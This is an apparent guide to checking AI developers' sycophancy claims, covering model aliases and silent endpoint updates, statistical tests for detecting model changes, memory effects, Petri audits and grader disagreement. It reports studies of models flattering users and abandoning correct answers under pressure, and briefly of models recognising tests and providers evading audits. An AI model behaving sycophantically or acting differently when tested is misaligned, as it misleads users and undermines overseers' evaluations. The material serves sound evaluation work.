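A name with a date in it, such as gpt-4o-2024-11-20, normally refers to a snapshot. OpenAI's model documentation page *ChatGPT-4o* says that snapshots let customers "lock in a specific version of the model". A name such as chatgpt-4o-latest is an alias, which points to whichever version the developer currently chooses. Two tests run under the same alias a few months apart may therefore test different models.

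An alias causes little trouble if every version behind it also has a dated name. In January 2026, for example, OpenAI moved the alias gpt-realtime-mini, used for a voice model, to a December version. Its *Changelog* for outside developers gave the dated name of the October version for anyone who still needed it. OpenAI's documentation lists no dated versions for chatgpt-4o-latest, so nobody could go back to an earlier one.

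Even a snapshot can behave differently if the software or hardware around it changes. In September 2026 OpenAI fixed a fault in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna processed images, and advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites infrastructure faults at Anthropic that degraded Claude's replies in 2025. The faults went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

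### The history of chatgpt-4o-latest

OpenAI launched chatgpt-4o-latest on 15 August 2024 as a "dynamic model" that would point to the latest GPT-4o used by ChatGPT. OpenAI recommended other models for most software and offered this one for trying its latest improvements to chat. The changelog's only entry for chatgpt-4o-latest is the launch, so developers had to read OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, which mainly cover ChatGPT, to learn when the model changed. The notes record updates to GPT-4o in September and November 2024 and in January, March and April 2025, but only the March entry mentions chatgpt-4o-latest.

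In that entry, OpenAI said it planned to bring the March improvements to a dated model "in the coming weeks". Willison (2025) welcomed the plan because he considered the alias risky to build on "due to its tendency to change without warning". OpenAI seems never to have released the dated model. The latest GPT-4o text snapshot in its retirement lists is from November 2024, and a user in the forum thread *New Update to ( gpt-4o-2025-03-26 ) is not available on dashboard?* also thought OpenAI had never released one.

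OpenAI announced the sycophantic update in a release note on 25 April 2025 and its withdrawal in another on 29 April. Neither note mentions the endpoint chatgpt-4o-latest, so someone who tested it on 28 April cannot tell from them which version replied. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reported on 26 April that the endpoint still pointed to the most recent ChatGPT model, so it probably served the flattering version for a few days. The emergency change to ChatGPT's system prompt may never have reached the endpoint, because outside programs normally supply their own system prompts.

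OpenAI's *Deprecations*, its list of retired and retiring models, records the endpoint's retirement. The company announced the retirement on 18 November 2025 and shut the endpoint down on 17 February 2026, four days after removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT. It recommended gpt-5.1-chat-latest as a replacement, but shut that endpoint down too, on 23 July 2026.

### What remains of the GPT-5 comparison

OpenAI compared GPT-5 with the most recent GPT-4o at the time, which outsiders could probably reach only as chatgpt-4o-latest. The table lists the endpoints relevant to a rerun, with the latest dates from OpenAI.

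| Endpoint | Use in a rerun | Shutdown date |
|---|---|---|
| chatgpt-4o-latest | Closest to the GPT-4o baseline | 17 February 2026 |
| gpt-5-chat-latest | Probably closest to gpt-5-main | 23 July 2026 |
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | Older GPT-4o | 23 October 2026 |
| gpt-5-2025-08-07 | Probably closest to gpt-5-thinking | 11 December 2026 |
| o3-2025-04-16 | The baseline missing from the sycophancy table | 11 December 2026 |
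| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 and gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | Stand-ins for the GPT-4o baseline | 14 January 2027 |

Outsiders can no longer rerun the comparison between gpt-5-main and GPT-4o, even if OpenAI releases the prompts and the grader. Until 11 December 2026, they can still compare gpt-5-thinking with the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, as a stand-in for the version OpenAI tested. The November 2024 version predates the January and March 2025 updates, so it might flatter users more or less than the version that scored 0.145.

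A checker can also compare GPT-5 with o3 until the same date. It makes sense to collect the replies first and grade them later.

OpenAI's policy is to give at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models, but it gave only three months' notice for the last two GPT-4o snapshots. It says some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a shutdown, so a checker could ask for this.

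### ChatGPT's default model in October 2025

On 3 October 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model, without renaming it. In the release note, OpenAI said the model would better recognise and support people in distress, but gave no scores. On 27 October it published a comparison with the 15 August version.

On a new test of emotional reliance, the share of replies that complied with OpenAI's policy rose from 0.507 for the August version to 0.976 for the updated one. OpenAI had not yet written this test when it launched the August version, so it ran the test on that version later. Outsiders could have done this with their own tests only if the August version had stayed available. The changelog has no entry that month for gpt-5-chat-latest, so it does not show whether or when that endpoint received the update.

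Not every score improved. The rate of false answers on short factual questions rose from 0.49 to 0.52. OpenAI did not include sycophancy in the comparison.

OpenAI has since become better at recording such changes. Its changelog has dated entries for updates to gpt-5.2-chat-latest in February 2026 and gpt-5.3-chat-latest in March. OpenAI introduced the current alias, chat-latest, in May and moved it to newer versions in June, August and October.

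The meaning of chat-latest has also changed. In June OpenAI described it as the latest Instant model used in ChatGPT, but in August as the latest model available to Plus and Pro subscribers. Someone who used it in August to find out what free users were getting may have tested a model those users could not choose.

### Other differences between the tested model and the app

Developers can alter how a chatbot responds to users without changing the underlying model. In January 2026 OpenAI updated ChatGPT's system prompt to make GPT-5.2 Instant's default personality more conversational. Someone who tested the model through an endpoint with no system prompt would have missed the change. Users can also adjust ChatGPT's personality, including its warmth.

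A few words in a system prompt can affect a model's advice. In *Loyalty Capture*, So and Imas (2026) asked eight models how much a fictional company should cut from an investment. Two sentences in the system prompt told the model that it reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor. When the chief executive's bonus was at stake, models that reported to the chief executive raised their recommended cuts by 8.1 percentage points, while those that reported to the auditor raised theirs by 4.3. The difference is small and statistically borderline, but the evidence about the investment was the same in both cases.

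The amount of reasoning can also change while the model's name stays the same. On 10 January 2026 OpenAI shortened the thinking time for some settings of GPT-5.2 Thinking and accidentally shortened it for the Extended setting, which users choose to get longer thinking. It restored the Extended setting on 4 February.

ChatGPT may also switch models during a conversation, so a sycophancy score for one model may not cover the whole conversation. In 2025 OpenAI used a router to send conversations showing signs of acute distress to reasoning models, and after the October update it sent them to GPT-5 Instant instead. Since March 2026, paying users who reach their limit for GPT-5.4 Thinking have received replies from the smaller GPT-5.4 mini. When OpenAI retired the GPT-5.1 models that month, existing conversations continued with newer models.

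### Memory

Most sycophancy tests start with an empty memory, but chat apps may store facts and opinions from earlier conversations. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, tested how this affects sycophancy. They invented conversations in which a user expresses a misconception, then asked the model a related question. They counted how often a model that had answered correctly without any history switched to the wrong answer that the user's belief favoured.

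On moral questions, GPT-5.2 did this in 5.7 percent of cases when it could see the whole earlier conversation. When the commercial memory product Mem0 supplied its stored notes instead, the rate was 41.2 percent. The rate was 18.1 percent with Zep and 34.3 percent with MemOS, two other memory products. The effect was much smaller on scientific and medical questions, where the rate was 1.1 percent with the full conversation and no more than 3.7 percent with any of the memory products.

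Bensal and colleagues think the main problem is that the products save the user's mistaken belief but not the correction that followed. When the simulated user accepted a correction, Mem0's rate on moral questions fell from 42.1 to 6.9 percent.

These results come from separate memory products, not from the memory built into ChatGPT or Claude. OpenAI said in May 2025 that memory had worsened sycophancy in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad increase. A checker can at least run the same prompts with an empty memory and with a fixed set of stored notes. If the sycophancy rates differ greatly, the score with empty memory applies only to people who turn memory off or have just signed up.

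### When another model answers for Claude Fable 5

Anthropic's safeguards for Claude Fable 5 made it hard for outside evaluators to know which model's answers they were scoring. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that classifiers screened each prompt for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or AI engineering. In Anthropic's own apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered flagged prompts. Through the API, which lets outside programs use a model, evaluators got a refusal unless they chose to have Opus 4.8 answer instead.

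Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, recorded the switch from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 in a separate log, not in the answer, so evaluators who saved only the answers could credit Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's work. In Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, the safeguards were triggered on about 35 percent of tasks. The pass rate was 22.8 percent on tasks that Fable 5 handled alone and 17.6 percent on tasks where Opus 4.8 took over.

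Evaluators handled these cases differently. Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, included Opus 4.8's answers in Fable 5's score. Vals AI, another testing company, published one set of scores that included them and another that counted every refusal as a failure. On a test of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18 percent in the first set and 55.56 percent in the second.

In a sycophancy test, the bias could go the other way and make the model look better, because a refusal contains no flattery. Suppose the safeguards block 100 of 500 prompts and the model flatters the user in 50 of the other 400. The sycophancy rate is 12.5 percent if the checker counts only the answers, but 10 percent if the checker also counts the refusals as good replies. Tests of whether models abandon correct answers often use medical questions, which might be especially likely to trigger a biology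 filter. A checker should report refusals separately, and do the same for answers from another model.

### Statistical tests of whether a model has changed

Researchers have developed tests that compare samples of text to determine whether two endpoints serve the same model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, supplied an early version. A checker sends the same prompts several times to a trusted reference and to the endpoint under suspicion, then compares the replies in pairs. In the version that worked best, the similarity of two replies is the number of positions at which they contain the same token, a word or part of a word. The distance between the two samples is then:

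average similarity within the first sample + average similarity within the second sample − 2 × average similarity between the samples

If the same model wrote both samples, replies should be about as similar between samples as within them, and the distance should be close to zero. To judge how large a distance chance could produce, the checker shuffles the replies between the two samples many times and recalculates the distance each time. If the real distance is larger than 95 percent of the distances from shuffling, the checker concludes that the models differ.

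The test had a median detection rate of 77.4 percent for altered versions of open models, using 25 prompts and an average of ten replies to each. The alterations included quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save money. Gao and colleagues then checked 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models, for less than a dollar each, and found that 11 differed from the files Meta had released. The test was much weaker at detecting the mildest form of quantization. When limited to comparing characters instead of tokens, it also missed about a quarter of swaps between some Llama models.

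For a closed model such as GPT-5, outsiders have no released files to use as a reference. They can compare an endpoint with its own earlier replies, which shows whether it has changed since they started watching, but not whether it matches the version the developer scored. To check that, they need the developer to publish replies from that version, which is another reason to ask for raw responses.

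The rank-based uniformity test of 2025, which *DiFR* (2025) summarises, also works well only for someone who can run the model locally. The checker runs a trusted copy of the model and finds where the endpoint's replies rank, by probability, among about 100 of the copy's own. If the models match, every rank should be equally likely.

Newer methods make regular monitoring much cheaper. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a test that uses log probabilities, the scores some endpoints return for how likely each next token was. The test costs about 14 cents a year for one endpoint, compared with $146 for the test by Gao and colleagues. The researchers checked 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. They had no independent record of what had changed, so some of these may be false alarms.

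Chauvin and colleagues avoid using log probabilities by looking for prompts for which a model is almost equally likely to produce either of two first tokens. The checker sets the temperature as low as possible, sends many short prompts three times each, and keeps those that produce more than one answer. Even a tiny change to the model can alter how often each answer appears, so the checker repeats these prompts later to see whether the mix has changed. For most commercial endpoints the researchers tried, finding such prompts took fewer than 1,500 requests.

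Developers can block these cheaper methods by limiting the settings they offer. OpenAI, for example, does not provide log probabilities for GPT-6 Astra or let users set its temperature. Checkers can still compare ordinary replies, as Gao and colleagues do. *You've Changed* (2025) similarly uses statistics of the text, and proposes shared "observatories" that would collect replies for many developers and spread the cost.

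A provider may also send only some requests to a different model, or recognise a test and serve the genuine model only during it. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) treats random substitution and benchmark evasion as ways to defeat an audit. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) tests relays, which pass requests on to a model run by someone else, and estimates the share of requests that went to the wrong model. Anyone who reaches a model through a relay has to trust both the relay and the developer, so using the developer's own endpoint is safer.

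None of these methods measures sycophancy. A harmless software update might set off an alarm, and a change to ChatGPT's system prompt would not change the endpoint's replies. But Gao and colleagues found that training a small Llama model on computer code detectably changed its continuations of Wikipedia articles. Training that makes a model more flattering may therefore also cause detectable changes in unrelated text.

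### A check for drift in sycophancy

The most direct check is to repeat a sycophancy test on the same endpoint. Suppose a checker sends 500 fixed prompts and finds 60 sycophantic replies one month and 90 the next. The rate has risen from 12 to 18 percent. To see whether chance could explain this, the checker first pools the two months, which gives 150 sycophantic replies out of 1,000, or 15 percent. The expected random variation in the difference between the months, called its standard error, is then:

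√(0.15 × 0.85 × (1/500 + 1/500)) ≈ 0.0226

Dividing the observed difference of 0.06 by 0.0226 gives a z-score of about 2.7. If nothing had changed, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur less than 1 percent of the time, so chance is an unlikely cause. The true increase could plausibly be anything from about 2 to 10 percentage points.

This calculation treats the two months as separate samples, but the checker used the same prompts in both, which allows a more sensitive test. Suppose 50 prompts produced flattery only in the second month and 20 only in the first. The z-score is then the difference between those counts divided by the square root of their sum, (50 − 20) / √70, or about 3.6. The checker needs a separate result for every prompt to calculate this.

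The grader may have changed instead of the model, particularly if the grader's name can also point to different versions over time. The checker can test this by having today's grader rescore last month's saved replies. If it now flags about 90 of them instead of 60, the apparent increase came from the grader.

A test of this size will usually miss smaller changes, such as a rise from 12 to 15 percent. Frequent testing also makes false alarms more likely. At a threshold with a 5 percent false alarm rate, twelve independent comparisons have a 46 percent chance of producing at least one. A checker who finds a suspicious rise should confirm it with a second run before announcing that the model has changed.

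### What to record, and why developers keep changing models

So and Imas set a good example for record-keeping. They give the dates of their main tests, the temperature and the relay they used, and list the exact endpoints, settings and prompts in appendices. For a sycophancy test, the record of each run should include:

- **The endpoint.** This means its full name, the company that served it, and any model identifier that came back with the replies.
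- **The date and time.** Developers may roll out an update over a day or more, so the times of the first and last requests are both useful.
- **The settings, including defaults.** OpenAI's default reasoning effort was "medium" for GPT-5 and "none" for GPT-5.1. A checker who left it unset would have compared one model that reasoned before answering with another that did not.
- **The system prompt and any memory.** The exact wording matters, and so does the fact that a field was empty.
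- **The raw outputs.** These should include refusals, errors and any log entry showing that another model answered.

The checker should keep the same details for the grader.

Developers have understandable reasons for updating models often. OpenAI wrote in August 2024 that it constantly adjusted its models in response to feedback and experiments, and that describing each change in behaviour precisely was still a research problem. Quick updates also let it fix harmful behaviour for everyone at once, as it did when it withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o. In June 2025 it withdrew a version of o4-mini after less than a week because its monitoring tools detected more flagged content. Keeping every old version running would use computing capacity that OpenAI says it wants for newer models, and few people would want a harmful version to stay available to the public.

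These are good reasons to replace models, but they don't explain why some versions have no dated name. OpenAI already dates many of its other models, and adding a date takes almost no effort, even for a version that soon disappears. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates to ChatGPT's models. If it also published a dated identifier for each one and attached it to every sycophancy score, outsiders would at least know which version each score described.

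## Running an independent replication with public tests

A checker who cannot get a developer's prompts or grader can still test whether the new model is less sycophantic than the old one. A careful replication has seven steps:

1. Turn the developer's claim into a prediction that could prove wrong.
2. Choose a public test that counts the same kind of sycophancy.
3. Fix the sample size and the analysis before seeing any results.
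4. Run the old and new models on the same days with the same settings.
5. Grade the replies with two models from different developers, and have people check a sample.
6. Check that the new model has not become stubborn or cold instead.
7. Publish the prompts, replies and grades.

### Turning the claim into a prediction

"GPT-5 is less sycophantic" is too vague to disprove, since a checker could always find some test on which it holds. A usable prediction names the two models, the behaviour and the smallest difference that would matter. For gpt-5-thinking, one could predict that gpt-5-2025-08-07 will give in at least a third less often than gpt-4o-2024-11-20 when a user disputes a correct answer without giving a reason. OpenAI reported a 72 percent fall on its own test, so the lower threshold of a third allows for the change of prompts. Anyone running this comparison has to collect the replies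 before OpenAI shuts down the GPT-5 endpoint on 11 December 2026.

Writing the prediction down also guards against hindsight. For *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) registered the design of an experiment with 1,500 people in advance and asked 249 researchers to predict the result. 82.3 percent of them expected a chatbot's advice to push people with opposite leanings further apart. The advice brought people closer together, even though the chatbot was measurably sycophantic, but either result would have been easy to explain afterwards.

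### Choosing a test that matches the claim

The academic test sets SycEval, SYCON-Bench and ELEPHANT measure quite different things. *FIGS* adds a second score, for coldness. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) extends SYCON-Bench to much longer arguments, and *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) offers a test that costs about a dollar per model and needs no AI grader.

| Test | What the model faces | What counts as sycophancy | Main weakness |
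|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | Escalating scripted rebuttals to its answers on mathematics and medicine | Any change of answer | Includes justified corrections |
| SYCON-Bench | Five-turn conversations, some built on a false fact or a stereotype | Reversing its position | Short, and does not separate giving in from a warranted change |
| ELEPHANT | Requests for personal advice and moral dilemmas | Protecting the user's self-image, including through indirect language | Includes appropriate warmth |
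| *FIGS* | 500 scenarios in which a simulated user sends five messages | Giving in without new reasons, slanted evidence, undue praise or blame, buried conclusions | English only, with one judge |
| Tang and colleagues | Up to 25 turns with a simulated user who never concedes | Asserting the user's false belief as its own view | Misses undue praise |
| Parikh | 20 everyday choices, answered yes or no | Agreeing more when the user adds "right?" | Depends on the wording of the neutral question |

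OpenAI has not disclosed which kinds of sycophancy its GPT-5 test provokes. A checker should therefore test separately whether the model gives in to users and whether it praises or validates them too readily, and report the two results separately. SycEval suits claims that a model holds to correct positions, if the checker excludes cases where the model was right to change its answer. ELEPHANT and the relationship scenarios in *FIGS* are a closer match for claims about personal advice, but neither recreates Anthropic's April 2026 stress test, in which the model took over a conversation that had already gone wrong.

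It also helps to know how a test's prompts were chosen. *FIGS* built two candidate prompts for each scenario, and when DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed only one of them, kept the one it failed. This puts DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at a disadvantage, so the test would be a poor way to measure whether its successor had improved.

### How Petri works

Petri is the public tool most similar to the audit that produced Anthropic's own figures. Anthropic released Petri in October 2025 and has since handed its development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds evaluation tools, so that outsiders would see its results as neutral.

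Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* describes an auditor model, a judge model and a target, which is the model under test. The auditor receives a seed, a short description of a scenario. One built-in seed concerns sycophancy towards a user in a manic episode. From the seed, the auditor invents the user, writes a system prompt and talks with the target for up to 30 turns. It can also invent tools and return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. The judge then reads the whole transcript, including the abandoned branches. It scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on up to 38 measures and cites particular messages to justify the scores.

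The auditor can go back and try again when the target resists, so a firm model may face more attempts than a compliant one. The score then depends on both how often the model flatters unprompted and whether a persistent user can coax it into flattery. To give both models the same number of attempts, a checker can switch this feature off.

A first run might use five of the seeds tagged for sycophancy, to see what the transcripts look like. The full set takes a few hours and costs a noticeable amount. Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results* recommends looking first at the measures of the audit itself, such as whether the scenario made sense, the conversation repeated itself or the target recognised the test. If a transcript fails on any of these, the checker should exclude or rerun that scenario for both models, so that the two averages cover the same scenarios.

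Petri also differs from Anthropic's internal audit in ways that affect the scores:

| | Petri | Internal audit |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | More than 170, all public | About 2,100 for Mythos 5.1, mostly private |
| Transcripts per model | 362 in Anthropic's January 2026 comparison | About 4,000 in recent cards |
| Judge | The checker's choice; three in January 2026, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | Mythos 5, for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 |
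| Auditor can write replies for the target | Off by default | Yes |
| Sycophancy | Excessive praise or validation of bad ideas, in version 2.0 | Unprompted excessive praise, agreement or contrition |

The definition for version 2.0 comes from *Petri*, an outside summary of the tool. It lists 362 scenarios, but Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) shows that there were 181, each run with two auditors.

Version 2.0 added 70 seeds and rewrote many old ones to make them more realistic. Anthropic compared its 4.5 models with their rivals two months before that release, so anyone rerunning the comparison should use the original version. For a new comparison, the realism filter is worth turning on. Together, the filter and the rewritten seeds reduced how often recent Claude models showed awareness of being tested, with a median drop of 47.3 percent.

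Scores from the internal audit and Petri are not interchangeable. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reports that the internal audit gave Opus 5 an average of 1.77 and Opus 5.5 an average of 1.60, on a scale that starts at 1. The score fell by 10 percent, or by 22 percent if measured from the scale's minimum. Anthropic reported its Petri 2.0 results on a scale from 0 to 1, while the current version uses 1 to 10. A checker can test whether Petri also scores Opus 5.5 lower than Opus 5, but should not expect a gap of 0.17.

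### Fixing the sample size and the analysis

OpenAI does not call its sycophancy score a share of replies. If 0.145 and 0.052 were shares, a checker could calculate how precisely a replication of a given size would measure the difference. With n prompts for each model, the 95 percent interval is:

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

Here p₁ is the old model's rate and p₂ is the new model's. The table also gives an interval for the relative reduction, calculated from the logarithm of the ratio of the two rates.

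| Prompts per model | Difference | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.035 to 0.151 | 29% to 82% |
| 2,000 | 0.075 to 0.111 | 56% to 71% |

With 200 prompts, a checker could show that sycophancy had fallen, but could hardly tell a modest improvement from a dramatic one. Detecting a change in rarer behaviour requires more prompts. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 10 to 5 percent, a checker needs about 435 prompts per model, and for a fall from 2 to 1 percent, about 2,300. Using the same prompts for both models and comparing the replies in pairs can reduce these numbers.

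Running each prompt several times adds less information than running the same number of different prompts. Suppose a checker runs 200 prompts ten times each, and results for the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5. The 2,000 replies then carry about as much information as 364 separate prompts. This is a problem for Petri, which has far fewer than 200 seeds about sycophancy if the tag covers only part of its library. Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom* can generate more scenarios from a description of a single behaviour. The scenarios depend on the starting configuration, so the checker should generate them once, use them for both models and publish the configuration.

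The plan should also say how long each conversation will last. Tang and colleagues used 100 questions that assumed a false fact and 100 that assumed a stereotype. They counted how many times each model had adopted the user's belief by a given turn:

| | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Sonnet 5 | Terra's rate compared with Sonnet's |
|---|---|---|---|
| False facts, by turn 5 | 25% | 42% | 40% lower |
| False facts, by turn 25 | 65% | 74% | 12% lower |
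| Stereotypes, by turn 5 | 0% | 9% | 100% lower |
| Stereotypes, by turn 25 | 20% | 21% | 5% lower |

Claude Sonnet 5 was also the judge, which may have affected its scores. Even with a perfect judge, someone could report a huge gap or almost none by choosing the stopping point, the main measure or the treatment of refusals after seeing these results.

### Running the models and grading the replies

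The checker should alternate requests between the old and new models, so that an outage or a silent update affects both. Both models need the same system prompt and comparable settings. Tests with a simulated user should be run more than once, because the user reacts to what the model writes and the conversation differs each time. *FIGS* reran three of its models, and their sycophancy rates moved by three to five percentage points.

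A test of whether a model gives in to users needs a control without any pressure, since models sometimes change their answers at random. Bensal and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 the same scientific and medical questions again without showing it the user's mistaken opinion. It switched from the right answer to the user's wrong answer in 1.3 percent of cases. When it could see the earlier conversation, the rate was 1.1 percent, so the user's opinion had no visible effect. Without the control, that 1.1 percent might have been mistaken for sycophancy.

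Two graders from different developers should score the same replies with the same instructions, which makes it easier to spot a result that depends on the choice of grader. Petri can rescore saved transcripts with a second grader, so the checker does not have to run the conversations again.

Two graders whose scores are closely correlated can still give different reductions in sycophancy. In *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same 5,000 replies, and their scores had a correlation of 0.95. But the average score for replies in the anti-sycophancy condition was 0.046 from GPT-4o-mini and 0.146 from Claude. If both had given an older model 0.30, the fall would have been 85 percent by GPT-4o-mini's scores and 51 percent by Claude's. Changing the grader mattered even more in the *FIGS* team's rerun of SycEval, where it cut the number of flagged items from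 93 to 40. A checker should therefore publish each grader's results separately instead of averaging them.

A random sample for the human check may contain very few sycophantic replies. Tang and colleagues instead took 50 turns in which the judge had found that the model gave in and 50 in which it had not. A person who could not see the judge's verdicts agreed with 88 percent of them. Estimating the overall rate from such a sample requires weighting each half by how common its verdict was in the full set.

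A replication needs at least two human graders, because people disagree about what counts as flattery too. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) had pairs of research assistants grade chatbot replies for eight behaviours, including sycophancy. The correlation between the two human graders was only 0.41, and each agreed more with GPT-5 than with the other. The graders should also be independent. In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) discloses that the five graders included the author and three relatives, and treats their ratings only as a consistency check.

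### Checking for overcorrection

A model that disagreed with everything would get a perfect score on many sycophancy tests. To catch this, a checker can include challenges in which the user is right. The following numbers are invented:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Gives in to 200 mistaken challenges | 40 | 10 |
| Accepts 200 justified corrections | 180 | 110 |
| Responds correctly overall | 340 of 400 | 300 of 400 |

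The new model gives in 75 percent less often, but it is worse at telling good objections from bad ones. Bensal and colleagues ran a real version of this check. When memory products had stored a user's correct belief, a model that had first answered wrongly switched to the right answer in 72 to 87 percent of moral cases but only about 40 percent of scientific and medical ones.

A replication needs a separate measure of coldness, because a test of sycophancy alone can show a large improvement and miss that the model has become colder. *FIGS* has 390 scenarios for sycophancy and 110 that test whether the model acknowledges what the user has shared, represents it accurately and leaves personal decisions to the user. The researchers ran eight models with an ordinary system prompt and again with one that told them to put accuracy first. With the second prompt, GPT-6 Astra's failure rate for sycophancy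 fell from 27.4 to 3.1 percent, but its failure rate on the other scenarios rose from 0.9 to 15.5 percent. Gemini 3.8 Flash's failure rate for sycophancy fell from 64.4 to 7.4 percent, and its rate on the other scenarios rose from 5.5 to 41.8 percent.

A third prompt, which also asked for proportionate warmth, avoided this trade-off. It cut Gemini's sycophancy rate to 24.9 percent without making it colder. The researchers had tuned that prompt to their own scoring rules, so it might work less well elsewhere. *FIGS* is also a weak test of stubbornness. It has a rule against ignoring good evidence, but no model broke that rule in any of the 16 runs, so a checker would still need to add tests in which the user rightly corrects the model.

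### Outside results on GPT-4o and GPT-5

In the summer of 2025, before GPT-5 came out, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran some of their internal alignment tests on the other's public models, and both published their findings that August. Anthropic simulated conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and with its own Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. It reported some sycophancy in every model except o3. OpenAI focused on other matters, including factual errors and resistance to attacks, so the exchange includes no OpenAI measurement of Claude's sycophancy.

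The exchange did not cover GPT-5, but it makes the lack of an o3 score in OpenAI's sycophancy table more important. If o3 was already much less sycophantic than GPT-4o, people who moved from o3 to gpt-5-thinking probably saw a smaller improvement than the reported 72 percent, or none.

Kirgis and colleagues tested the newer comparison, between GPT-4o and GPT-5, directly in both the ChatGPT app and through the endpoints. Each conversation began with one of 14 messages about conspiracies, delusions or pseudoscience, and another model played the user for 20 turns. Both models received all 14 messages in both settings, for a total of 56 conversations. The researchers counted sycophancy, escalation, reinforcement of delusions and harmful advice, giving more weight to stronger cases. In the app, GPT-4o showed about three times as much of this behaviour per turn as GPT-5.

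This agrees with the direction of OpenAI's claim. GPT-5's score was about two-thirds lower, close to the reductions OpenAI reported of 64 percent for gpt-5-main and 69 percent for free users. But the similarity is no evidence that OpenAI's percentages are accurate, because the outside score combines four behaviours in conversations with a troubled user, while OpenAI measured sycophancy alone on messages resembling ordinary traffic. GPT-5 also still averaged nearly one instance of sycophancy per turn, far more than a reader would guess from OpenAI's score of 0.052. Much of that is probably due to the difficult prompts and to a scoring system that can count several instances in one reply.

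Testing through an endpoint instead of the app also changed the result. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much bad behaviour through its endpoint as in the app, while GPT-5 showed less. Someone who tested only the endpoints would have found that bad behaviour fell by more than 80 percent from GPT-4o to GPT-5. Dish, an add-on for the latest version of Petri, can narrow the gap between endpoint and app by running tests with a model's real system prompt and surrounding software. This is easier for Claude than for models with secret prompts, because Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its Claude app.

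Kirgis and colleagues also compared their endpoint results from early October 2025 with an earlier run of the same 14 prompts from mid-August. GPT-4o had barely changed. GPT-5 had shown roughly ten times as much bad behaviour as good in August, and the reverse in October. This suggests that the endpoint had changed by then, perhaps with the update to ChatGPT's default model that began on 3 October, so the October results may come from a better model than the one in the August system card.

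Parikh's test is less favourable to GPT-5. It measures how much agreement changes when a user choosing a cat's name replaces "Is Luna the better choice?" with "Luna is the better choice, right?" GPT-4o and GPT-5 both agreed eight percentage points less often with the second version, so GPT-5 showed no improvement. The most likely explanation is that the test defines sycophancy differently. Choosing a cat's name involves no false belief, distress or request for praise, so a model could improve in all those situations without changing its answer about Luna.

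### Outside results on later models

Parikh's results for Claude are consistent with Anthropic's general claim that its newer models are less sycophantic. Adding "right?" reduced agreement by 12 points for Opus 4.1, 19 for Haiku 4.5 and 42 for Opus 4.6. But when users stated the same preference as "I've settled on Luna", 105 of the 106 models agreed more often than with the neutral question, by 24 points on average. All the models that clearly resisted "right?" agreed with this version at least as often as with the neutral one. They may have learned to resist only one phrasing, in which case users who phrase things differently would benefit little.

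The wording of the neutral question also affects the result. For Haiku 4.5, the 19-point drop grew to 51 points when the question was "Should I go with Luna?" When the prompt named both cats, the drop almost disappeared, because the model agreed with only 2 percent of the neutral questions. Across six model families, newer releases resisted "right?" more with the original wording but showed no clear trend with "Should I go with Luna?"

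Anthropic claimed that its 4.5 models beat all their rivals on Petri's sycophancy evaluation, but it made that claim before GPT-5.2 was released. When Anthropic ran Petri 2.0 in January 2026, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 performed similarly and had the best results overall, though that comparison covered many behaviours besides sycophancy. Neither comparison is independent, because Anthropic ran both.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra has no sycophancy figure, but *FIGS* provides one. The model failed 27.4 percent of the sycophancy scenarios with the ordinary prompt, close to Grok 4.6's 26.2 percent, the lowest rate among the eight models. With 390 scenarios, the margin of error on each figure is more than four points, so the difference between the two could be chance. Comparing Astra's rate with GPT-5's 0.052 would not show that sycophancy has risen, because *FIGS* applies sustained pressure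 in scenarios built to provoke failures.

Keough's study of Google's Gemini models shows how much a comparison with only the previous version can miss. The study used 350 prompts and three system prompts, and scored 8,830 replies from eight models on a scale from 1 to 5, with higher scores meaning more sycophancy. Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 1.43, Gemini 2.5 Pro 1.94 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview 1.42. Measured from the scale's minimum of 1, the newest model was 55 percent less sycophantic than 2.5 Pro but no better than 2.0 Flash. Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, which had the lowest score of all the models, was also the main judge. An outside judge, DeepSeek V3, gave lower scores on average than the Gemini judge did. This suggests that the Gemini judge was not generally lenient, but the comparison was too small to rule out a bias towards its own replies.

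Conlon and Schwardmann sent 60 opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies and measured how far the first reply favoured the user's initial leaning. They found no trend towards more sycophancy over time. This counts against the fear that competition is making chatbots steadily more flattering, but it does not support a claim that any particular model has improved.

### Reading and publishing the result

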